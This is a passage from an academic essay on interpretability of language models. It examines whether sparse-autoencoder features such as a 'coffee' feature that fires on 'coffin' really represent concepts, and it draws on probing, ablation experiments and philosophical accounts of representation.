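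3. *For how many purposes?* Under the clamp, the feature affected advice, stories and self-description, which is far more than the toad's prey signal does. Its direction lies close to those of features for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo*, according to Anthropic, but closeness shows how the model arranges its features, not what it does with them. Without any mention of clamping, Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reports that "bridge" and "California" appeared in Claude's internal activity when researchers told it to think about the bridge while copying an unrelated sentence.

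4. *Can it be mistaken, and can anything correct it?* If training gave the feature the function of representing the bridge, then its activity in a conversation about $10 is an error. But the researchers forced that error on the model, as a finger does on a thermostat. A better case would be a natural one, such as a description of another orange suspension bridge that activated the feature strongly and led the model to give the wrong name. As for correction, the model's usual answer that it is an AI did not stop it from claiming to be a bridge. With a different feature, for hatred and slurs, Templeton and colleagues saw something closer to correction. At 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemnation of what it had just written.

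5. *What can the system infer with it?* The toll and the cables might be conclusions drawn from the bridge's presence, or just words that often appear near its name. The Bryant example suggests a way to find out. Researchers could describe the bridge without naming it and ask which county lies at its northern end, then ablate the feature and see whether the answer changes. To make memorised phrases less useful, they could add an invented fact, such as that the city has just repainted the bridge blue, and ask what colour a driver leaving San Francisco to the north would see.

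## The coffee feature that fires on coffins

Only Anthropic can run further tests on the bridge feature, because nobody else has access to the inside of Claude 3 Sonnet. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) therefore looks for a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download. It uses Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features each. Another language model, o4-mini, had labeled the features based on texts that activated them. To steer the model, the researchers multiply the feature's direction by a coefficient and add the result to the model's activations, so a coefficient of 0 changes nothing. These coefficients can't be compared with the bridge feature's setting of 10, which is a multiple of that feature's natural maximum.

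The closest match was feature 18/9463 (layer 18, feature 9463), labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fires on "coffee" and "espresso" in a passage about a busy café, and it also fires on German and Japanese translations of the passage. The researchers wrote sixteen test sentences at four levels of relatedness to coffee, from one about quantum fluctuations to one about a mug of dark roast. The feature's average and maximum activity rose at each level. When they steered the model with this feature at a coefficient of 2, it completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

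The feature does not fire on "ristretto", "portafilter" or "crema". The sixteen sentences are also an easy test of specificity, because the unrelated ones are about physics, irrigation, ice caps and beetles, and none contains a word that merely looks like "coffee". In a separate list of short phrases, the feature seems to fire on part of the word "Coffin" standing alone.

### Words that begin with "coff"

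Feature 29/30028, close to the model's output, has the label "references to coffee". Its firing depends on how Llama divides text into tokens. The ordinary word "coffee" is a single token, while "coffin" begins with the token "coff". The feature fires on "coff", in "coffeeshop" as well as in "coffin". The label is therefore wrong about "coffin", and also about the café passage, where "coffee" appears whole and the feature doesn't fire at all.

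Ronge and colleagues gave the model the opening "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the". It normally continued with "coffin into the grave". When they steered the feature down to −20, the model wrote "casket into the ground".

This result weakens the case for the bridge feature, which relied partly on a match between firing and steering. The coffee feature shows the same match. It fires on words that begin with "coff", and pushing it down removed the word "coffin". But the model still had the mourners lower a box for a dead body, so it had kept the idea. A match between firing and steering shows that the later layers connect the direction with whatever activates it, which may be only a spelling.

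The same difficulty affects the definition that Ronge and colleagues adopt from the philosopher Freiesleben. On this definition, part of a model represents a concept if it activates when the input contains instances of the concept, and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. Feature 29/30028 seems to meet this definition for the concept "word beginning with *coff*", which may be a legitimate concept but is different from the concept of coffee.

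The casket sentence is only one completion, and a push of −20 can disturb a model in many ways. The same push on a drinks feature in layer 18 turned a sentence about breakfast into one about bags for books and clothes. A useful control would be to push an unrelated layer 29 feature down by the same amount and check that "coffin" still appears.

Steering upwards gives a more misleading result. At coefficients of 10 and 20, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with fluent sentences about coffee, as if the label were correct. At 50, it broke down into repetitions of "Coffe". A feature that only promotes "coff" could produce the same results, because coffee is the obvious drink that begins with those letters. The cream and sugar can then follow from the word "coffee" itself, as the orange towers might have with the bridge feature. Here the firing pattern independently supports that explanation.

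The researchers found two more features whose labels look right or wrong depending on the prompt:

| Label | What it fires on | Steering that seems to fit the label | Steering that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | The token "coff" | Up: a favourite drink becomes coffee | Down: "coffin" becomes "casket" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | "Morocco", but also "morsel" and "morals" | Up: a country in North Africa becomes Morocco, with Rabat as its capital | Up: "My day starts" leads to "in the morning" and a "morning routine" |
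| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | "Exposure" to noise, to new ideas and in photography | Down: advice on chemical experiments no longer mentions protective glasses | Down: a photographer adjusts "the way a picture looks" instead of the "exposure" |

The exposure feature is harder to classify than the other two. Photographic exposure means subjecting film or a sensor to light, so the feature could arguably stand for the general idea of being subjected to something. However, the steered model discussed shutter speed, aperture and ISO, the settings that control exposure, so it kept the subject while avoiding the word. Better evidence would come from sentences that express the idea without the word, such as "he worked among asbestos for years" or "she left the shutter open too long". *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous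 Words* (2025) examines whether SAE features separate the meanings of a single ambiguous word. It reports that the model's deeper layers help to separate them, but that SAEs designed for a better balance of accuracy and sparsity do not necessarily separate them better.

A label can also make a feature look more closely tied to words than it is. Feature 18/7546 is labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it fires on what follows "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", and not on "coffee" alone. Ronge and colleagues treat this as a failure of interpretation, and the label is certainly wrong. But the description "something that somebody drinks" would cover both phrases, which share no words, so the feature seems closer to an idea than to a spelling.

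### How often well-labelled features stay silent

Ronge and colleagues present selected examples, which show that bad labels exist but not how common they are. They acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels, including three labelled "references to coffee" that behaved differently. They also found a "climate change" feature that fires on over 96% of tokens.

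Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured one kind of failure on a larger scale. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it and asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write ten new texts with whatever those 15 had in common. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of the new texts on which it fires. The language model was given no label for the feature, so a bad label could not lower the score.

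The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on the middle of Google's Gemma 2 2B. From a random sample of 10,000 features, the researchers kept those that fired often enough to supply 15 examples and still fired on at least 90% of those examples when each was cut to about 20 tokens. This left 2,061 features. Of these, 1,347 also did very well on a standard test of whether a written description predicts where the feature fires. But 82 of the 1,347 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

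The new texts might have been poor imitations, so the researchers had human judges compare texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where the texts had come from. The judges rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

Only about 6% of the well-labelled features fired on half the texts or fewer, so these results are not evidence that most features are unreliable. But the filters removed nearly four-fifths of the sample, and Tian and colleagues note that requiring features to fire on short extracts may favour simple ones. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline appeared in all seven types of SAE they compared. The bridge feature comes from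 an SAE with 34 million features, though in a different model.

One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. If a feature for algebra always fires together with a feature for mathematics, the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by switching off the mathematics feature whenever the algebra feature is on. The mathematics feature then misses algebra, even though its label covers it.

A high sensitivity score, however, doesn't show whether a feature detects a thing or only the word for it. One feature in the study fires on "resource" in program code, in a question about a folder and in a remark that a check isn't "resource intensive". New texts in the same style also contain "resource", so a feature that detects only the word can score perfectly. The new texts would have to keep the subject but avoid the words the examples share to separate the two cases.

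### What a sample of features responds to

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether features could be the basic parts from which a model builds the meanings of words, as "king" might consist of *royal*, *male* and *leader*. One example is the word "growing" in a line from *Moby-Dick* about growing grim. Grindrod chose it because few features were active, which should make the parts of its meaning easy to see. In a small SAE, only four features contribute noticeably. One fires on forms of the word "grow", another fires on words ending in "-ing", a third seems to predict "me" or "myself", and the last fires on verbs about the body. The first feature alone accounts for most of what "growing" means, and the others mostly concern its grammar and its place in the sentence.

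Grindrod then lists 25 randomly chosen features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their labels include salt, roofs, air conditioning, sports injuries, video compression, the phrase "working on" and the programming keyword "namespace". Another 25 come from a Matryoshka SAE, a design that encourages some features to be general. These include forms of the verb "to be", the word "the" and the punctuation around quoted speech.

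Only two of the first 25 labels explicitly name a word or phrase, but the other 23 features may also track words rather than things. "References to salt" could describe a feature that fires on the token "salt" or one that also fires on "the white stuff you put on chips". The salt feature more likely fires just on the token, because it comes from the earliest layer in the sample, where the model has had little chance to combine a word with its context. Grindrod's sample therefore shows how varied features are, but not how many of them track words.

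An analogy in the same paper explains why an SAE need not find meanings. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips will be identical, so a person could rebuild all the words from a smaller set of strips, but the strips would have no meanings. Likewise, a set of features can rebuild a model's activity without each feature standing for something. Grindrod grants, though, that so many features having recognisable subjects is evidence that SAEs do better than the strips.

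### Is the fault in the SAE?

A defender of features can say that the feature's firing on "coffin" shows a bad label or a bad SAE, not a lack of concepts in Llama. The label is easy to correct to "the token *coff*", but under that label the feature is an accurate detector of a piece of spelling, which is what the critic said it was.

Blaming the SAE is more promising, since there is a reason why SAEs might favour words over ideas. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, illustrate it with text in which a model reasons step by step. Such text often contains a stable cue such as "wait", while the reasoning itself varies widely. They represent the model's activity on such text as

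$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of the cue and $\mathbf{g}$ is random variation spread over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. Suppose that an SAE already has all $k$ directions, at right angles to one another, and must only decide how active each should be. If $h_i$ is the activity along direction $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, the best value for feature $i$ is

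$$z_i = \text{sign}(h_i)\,\max\left(|h_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

Every value shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and any value smaller than that becomes zero. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 directions of variation, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. A typical value in the other directions is 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, and about 95% of these values become zero. The cue and the variation began equally strong, but the cue keeps 64% of its squared strength and the variation keeps about 1%. A real SAE must also learn its directions, so Ma and colleagues offer this as a reason for suspicion, not a proof.

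They then tested features that earlier methods would pick out as "reasoning features" because they fire more on reasoning than on other text. In 22 combinations of model, layer and data, they took a few of the words each feature fires on most and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features fired. For the rest, a language model searched for counterexamples and found unrelated text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the features passed every test. Steering a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and so appear to reconsider, much as the "coff" feature made Llama appear to like coffee.

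To show that the SAE is at fault, a defender needs another method that finds the missing features in the same activity. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come close in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained SAEs on activity averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, rather than on single tokens. In random samples of 1,000 features, 34.8% responded to a shared meaning or function that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE trained on the same text. After the researchers removed cue words such as "wait", the passage-level SAE still detected 66% of the places where a model went back on a step, while the standard ones detected under 5%.

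So the standard SAEs had missed information in the model's activity. This supports the defender, but about two-thirds of even the better SAE's features lacked a clear meaning of this kind. An average over a passage may also reflect the passage's general vocabulary. The defender still has to show that the model itself uses what the new features detect.

### Features for words and features for things

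Another reply is that 29/30028 does detect spelling, as one should expect. A model that writes text has to choose tokens, so it needs states that concern tokens, especially near its output. Such states can coexist with others that concern coffee, just as a person who has the concept of coffee also knows how to spell it.

There is some evidence for this from Llama. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "coff" feature, the model used a synonym, "casket". When they steered the layer 18 feature with a coefficient of −2, the subject changed. Without steering, the model had continued a sentence about something in a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil with "100% Arabica coffee". With steering, it wrote "100% natural" and praised the vitamins, rather than switching to a related word such as "espresso". With a coefficient of −1, its description of a different breakfast included water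 instead of a cup of coffee. These are single completions, but they differ in the way one would expect if the first feature concerned a word and the second its subject.

Serbian allows a more controlled comparison, because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet and can convert one into the other exactly. In Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, the two versions of a sentence have no tokens in common. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active at the end of each version, their overlap is

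$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Across Gemma models of five sizes, the average was 0.58 for the same sentence in two alphabets and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. For the same sentence, it rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. Features that respond only to particular tokens could not produce this result.

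In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested a larger change by comparing 300 English sentences with Russian paraphrases. The average overlap was 0.39, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The general pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs, where Ronge and colleagues found the "coff" feature. Word detectors and features that respond to meaning therefore seem to coexist.

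The labels still overstated what the features detect. Karne took features that had labels about content and had fired on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase. In a late layer of Gemma, these features failed to fire on 7.3% of English rewordings but on 30.1% of Serbian versions. The failure rate was 34.6% for Serbian in Cyrillic and 25.6% for the same sentences in Latin script. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

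These gaps are weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, because it may just process the rarer script less well. A person who reads Cyrillic badly may miss that a sentence is about a skier and still have the concept of an athlete. The more serious limitation is that overlap shows what features respond to, not what the model does with them. To establish that a feature stands for coffee, a defender would need to show that it fires on descriptions of coffee that don't use coffee words and ignores lookalikes such as "coffin". The defender would also need to show that removing the feature makes the model worse at questions about coffee without harming its spelling or its knowledge of tea.

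### People make mistakes too

A person glancing at a sign may misread "coffin" as "coffee", and many people who drink coffee every day do not know what a ristretto is. If such lapses are compatible with having the concept of coffee, a feature's lapses might be too.

The comparison works better for "ristretto" than for "coffin". People often don't know every case at the edges of a concept they have. But someone who misreads the sign briefly thinks it is about coffee and may expect a café, while there is no evidence that Llama processes "coffin" as being about coffee. The feature fires on "coff", which is in the word, and the model continues sensibly about the funeral. As with the frog and the pellet, calling the response a mistake assumes an answer to what the state represents.

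The defender would therefore need evidence that the model treats the coffin as coffee. One could check whether the feature's firing on "coffin" makes words such as "cup" or "caffeine" more likely, and whether this effect disappears as the context becomes more clearly about a funeral. One could also ask Llama what "ristretto" means. If it answers correctly when feature 18/9463 doesn't fire, it can define this kind of coffee without that feature.

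### The five questions

1. *What exactly makes it fire?* Feature 29/30028 fires on the token "coff", and "coffee" describes it badly in both sensitivity and specificity. Feature 18/9463 fires on many coffee words in at least three languages. A rival description is that it responds to a multilingual list of such words, with "ristretto" missing from the list. A sentence about "the hot black drink that keeps students awake" would help to decide, because it identifies coffee without using any of them.

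2. *Does the system normally use it?* Steering shows that both features can affect the output. But Ronge and colleagues report no ablations of either feature. It is also unclear how much the layer 18 feature matters when four other features in that layer have coffee in their labels.

3. *For how many purposes?* The "coff" feature seems to help with one thing, choosing or recognising words that begin that way, even though those words occur in texts about cafés and funerals alike. A variety of subjects is therefore not the same as a variety of uses. Feature 18/9463 affected sentences about a favourite drink and about breakfast, which is a narrower range than the bridge feature showed.

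4. *Can it be mistaken, and can anything correct it?* If the "coff" feature represents a spelling, it is right about "coffin". The layer 18 feature is a better candidate for error, because it otherwise behaves like a coffee feature and yet seems to fire on part of "Coffin" standing alone. Nobody has tested whether that activity affects what the model writes next, or whether a following phrase such as "lay in the chapel" cancels the effect.

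5. *What can the system infer with it?* The Swedish breakfast comes closest to an inference. The prompt didn't mention coffee, but the model identified it from a description, and suppressing feature 18/9463 prevented this. Suppression might have blocked only the answer and left the reasoning intact. A stricter test would use the same description but ask which stimulant the drink contains, so that the right answer is "caffeine" and the model never has to write "coffee". Since the feature may also respond to "caffeine" itself, a further question could ask which part of the plant people roast.

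## Information that a network carries but does not use

Ronge and colleagues report no ablations of their coffee features, so Llama may hardly use them. Experiments on other networks show that this is possible.

Many of these experiments use probing. Researchers run sentences through a network, save the internal activity $\mathbf{h}$ for each one, and train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the sentence from $\mathbf{h}$ alone. The simplest probe for a yes-or-no property, such as whether the main verb is in the past tense, is a weighted sum with a cut-off:

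$$\text{past tense if } \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b > 0$$

If the probe does well on new sentences, the activity carries information about tense. The network may not use that information, because researchers add the probe from outside and the network itself may contain nothing that reads the activity in the same way. Researchers have nevertheless often taken a probe's success as a sign that the network relies on tense.

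### Tense that no answer depended on

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make a version of the task in which tense could not help, they started with about 393,000 pairs of sentences and kept the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They also trained the same kinds of network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

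A probe then predicted the tense of other sentences, a task in which guessing would be right half the time. In one type of network, it was right 82.8% of the time after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the ordinary training. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. The verbs in the probe's test sentences did not appear in its training sentences, so it had not simply memorised verbs.

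The networks started with a list of numbers for each word, which another program had learned from a large body of text, and most of the information came from these lists. When the researchers started from random numbers instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training.

Networks can also pick up useless information by themselves, as an experiment with an artificial task showed. The inputs were pairs of strings made of *a* and *b*, and the right answer depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* into half the strings at random. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Training rewards a network for right answers, which puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard information.

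These networks are simple by current standards, and none is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. But the point applies more widely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding about human vision. Researchers can read the category of an object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

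### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly on BERT, a transformer that learned to fill in missing words. They trained a probe for a property and deleted the direction it relied on:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

The researchers then trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until a probe could do little better than always guessing the most common answer. For a property with many possible values, they deleted several directions in each round. BERT then predicted the word from the altered activity. As a control, the researchers deleted the same number of random directions.

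| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | BERT's accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
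| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe was 85% accurate at identifying the starts of phrases, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet deleting this information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's predictions worsened when each property was deleted, although six is too few to measure a correlation well.

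The first row shows why the control matters. Deleting 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activity leaves only 30 dimensions, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage. The two rows for parts of speech are much better evidence that BERT uses a property.

The result for phrases has limits too. BERT scored 94% because the word it had to predict was visible in the sentence. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's own training, accuracy started at 57.7%, and deleting information about where phrases start and end lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, slightly more than random deletion did. Elazar and colleagues also deleted the information only just before the final prediction, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. The experiment therefore shows only that BERT hardly uses phrase boundaries at that stage.

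### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Unlike BERT and the other networks, the transformers that Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* had weights that were partly or entirely random. They were versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Some versions had the weights that the model started with before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the parts that turn tokens into numbers and back.

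A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. The language model then used the description to judge whether the feature had fired on marked words in a set of texts. The researchers scored 100 features from each SAE this way. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. In a control version, every occurrence of a token received new random numbers, and the scores were close to chance.

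The control suggests where the features in random networks come from. In the other versions, the token "papers" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time. Suppose that the activity is a sum of a few directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each present to a degree $z_i$, and that a layer multiplies it by random weights $\mathbf{W}$. The result is

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{W}\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i = \sum_i z_i\,(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{d}_i)$$

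The directions have changed, but the amounts $z_i$ are the same, so an SAE could find much the same features as before. Real layers do more than multiply, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks can preserve or even increase this kind of structure. They leave open how much this explains their main result.

One feature in an untrained Pythia model fires on "papers", whether the text is about abrasive papers, student papers or a vehicle's papers. Another, in a model with random weights, fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automatically generated description of this feature mentions people or entities with authority over something. Both features resemble the "coff" feature in Llama, but neither network had been trained.

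To find a difference that the scores had missed, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its activity that falls on token $t$, the spread is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires on one token has a spread of 0, and a feature that fires equally on eight tokens has a spread of 3. The average spread rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and were also easy to describe.

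Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score cannot show that a feature reflects learning, not that trained and random models have the same features. They tested one family of models, and the random versions of the smaller models scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. They also cite two earlier studies in which similar measures distinguished trained networks from random ones, one on single-layer transformers and the other on networks that process chess games.

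In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE instead of the model. They trained SAEs on a normal, fully trained Gemma model but held some of each SAE's directions at or near their random starting values. In the most successful version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. This version's features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. It also matched the ordinary SAE on a test of editing facts, such as making Gemma place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

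These directions were less random than they sound, because training could still change them substantially. Gemma's activity has 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with an unrelated one. When the researchers fixed the decoder directions completely, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. It does show that researchers can edit a fact fairly well by changing many features together, even if the model itself doesn't use any single one of them.

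### Conditions meant to exclude such cases

The "papers" feature in an untrained network is one of the clearest examples of a mere detector. Philosophers have proposed conditions that should separate such states from real representations.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) uses the same three criteria that Millière and Buckner list (information, use and the possibility of error) and turns each into a test relative to some task.

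A successful probe is enough to show that a network's activity carries information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers make the activity less informative about the property, check that probes for other properties still give nearly the same answers, and see whether performance gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If researchers remove the information that the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the researchers have disturbed something else.

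The test for misrepresentation works like Millière and Buckner's test with singular and plural verbs. Harding imagines a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting the model's activity to indicate a noun should make it accept the sentence.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for representation. A state must carry information about something, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state must play a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's as well as about the streets. On Yetman's account,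 it represents only the streets to someone who uses it to navigate.

Yetman leaves out Harding's misrepresentation condition because errors need not cause failure. A map that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly still works for a driver who stays on the highways. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also calls the condition redundant for its own purposes. But Yetman's example is more a problem for Harding's test than for the condition. The side streets on the map are wrong, which is all the condition requires. The test could miss this error because correcting the side streets would not help a driver who never uses them.

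The table applies both accounts to three states. Claude 3 Sonnet used the California feature to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played.

| Condition | "Papers" feature, untrained network | California feature, trained model | Thermostat's strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information (both accounts) | Yes, about a token | Yes | Yes, about temperature |
| The system uses the information for a task (Harding) | No | Yes, for that question | Yes |
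| Misrepresentation is possible (Harding) | No | Probably, but the ablations did not test it | Yes |
| Exploitable, enables robust behaviour, part of the mechanism (Yetman) | No | Probably, on evidence from few prompts | Yes |

The "papers" feature fails because its effects do not help the network do anything. Deleting the feature would change the output, but Heap and colleagues note that the random models predict text very badly whether they run on their original activity or on the SAE's version of it.

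If a researcher attached a trained final layer that used the feature to sort messages about papers from other messages, the feature would then pass the test of use without itself changing. Whether a state is a mere detector therefore depends on the system around it, as Dennett also suggested with his example of the enriched thermostat.

### Why the thermostat is hard to exclude

The strip has already passed the tests for information and use, and it also passes Harding's test for misrepresentation. If a warm finger has bent it in a cold room, bending it back starts the furnace, so correcting the state improves performance. The strip also meets Yetman's conditions, since the thermostat keeps the room at the right temperature in different weather and with the door open or closed.

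Yetman's conditions are sufficient for representation, and Yetman takes no position on whether they are necessary. The account therefore implies that the thermostat's strip represents temperature, but it leaves open whether the "papers" feature represents anything.

Both philosophers make remarks that suggest a way to exclude the thermostat. Yetman introduces representations by contrasting them with reflexes and with feedback loops that continuously control some quantity, as a thermostat does, but the four conditions do not include this contrast. One could add a condition that the system must process its internal stand-ins over time before it acts. Harding says that it is natural to explain complex tasks in terms of representation when they have no other clear explanation. This would exclude the thermostat because we understand it so well, which is much the same reason that Bennett gave.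 But a future engineer might understand a language model just as well, and the model would then be excluded too.

Defenders of features can also accept that the strip represents temperature. Neither account is a theory of concepts, and Yetman explicitly leaves open whether a language model's representations are concepts.

### What training might add

Beckmann and Queloz suggested that the bridge feature can be in error, citing Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's argument that training gives internal states functions by selecting them for their effects. If so, a trained network's states would have functions that an untrained network's states lack.

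Applied to the California feature, the argument might run as follows. At each step, training changes a weight $w$ a little in the direction that reduces the prediction error $L$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose that some activity indicates California, and that a weight in a later layer uses this activity to make "Sacramento" more likely. If this improves predictions, training strengthens the weight. The activity then has its effect partly because of what it indicated, like the tone state in Dretske's rat. It has the function of indicating California, so it is in error if it occurs when the text is about Nevada. The "papers" feature has no such history in its network, so nothing makes any of its firings a mistake.

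Defining a feature's function by its training history separates trained networks from random ones, but not every feature of a trained network has a function. The networks that Ravichander and colleagues studied carried information about tense that their training task did not require. A defender therefore has to show that a particular feature helped to reduce errors during training. Harding adds that language models go through several stages of training with different goals, which makes it harder to say what a state's function is.

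The function might also concern text rather than the world. Early training rewards a model for predicting words, so the feature's function might be to indicate that a text is about California, rather than anything about the place. Harding reports that Mollo and Millière think a model's states can represent more than language only if its task involves the world, and that they think later stages of training encourage such tasks.

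Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects more broadly that theories that explain content by learning or function assume a system already organised to use its states as representations, and so do not explain how that organisation arises. Dretske's account, for example, assumes a system in which an indicator can come to control behaviour. Wu also distinguishes representation from statistical encoding, which only compresses regularities in data. In a real representation, an error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just according to an observer.

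The first part of this objection is less serious for language models. An untrained transformer already has the connections through which one state can come to control another, but hardly anyone thinks that it represents California. We can therefore assume such connections without assuming representation.

The point about error is harder to answer. A separate program calculates the prediction error during training and is absent when people use the model. If the model then names the wrong capital, its answer is wrong by the standard that the function provides, but this argument doesn't show that the model can notice the error, which is the ability Allen asked for in animals.

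### How an intervention can mislead

Every test of whether a network uses information depends on changing a state and observing the effect. The result can be misleading because, as Makelov and colleagues warn, an intervention may work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

A small example shows how. Suppose that a model's activity has two parts, $(a, b)$. The first part is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second part would make later layers choose a plural verb, but ordinary text always leaves it at 0, and the model gets its verbs right by some other route. A researcher studies the direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Activity along it distinguishes plural from singular perfectly. The researcher takes a singular sentence, with activity $(-1, 0)$, and raises its activity along $\mathbf{v}$ to the value for a plural one:

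$$(-1,\, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{v} = (0,\, 1)$$

Now $b$ is 1, and the model writes a plural verb. The direction fires for plurals and produces plurals, but the model never uses it. Deleting activity along $\mathbf{v}$ would also mislead, because it too moves $b$ away from 0. Changing $a$ and $b$ separately would reveal the problem, since $a$ has no effect and $b$ never varies in ordinary text.

A published reply to Makelov and colleagues argues that their definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept. A direction that a model uses can easily include a part that later layers ignore, so this split alone does not discredit the direction. It matters more whether the part with the effect varies naturally. The risk of an illusion is greatest when researchers search for a direction that has the desired effect when changed. Templeton and colleagues found the bridge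 feature without looking at its effects, so it is less likely to be an accidental mixture of this kind.

Even when a state matters, its function may remain unclear. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is what the component does. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once. When researchers destroy the region permanently, the singing gets worse but later recovers. The sudden loss had disturbed other circuits that depended on the region. Ablating a component of a language model can mislead in the opposite direction, because later components sometimes compensate and make the ablated one look less important than it was.

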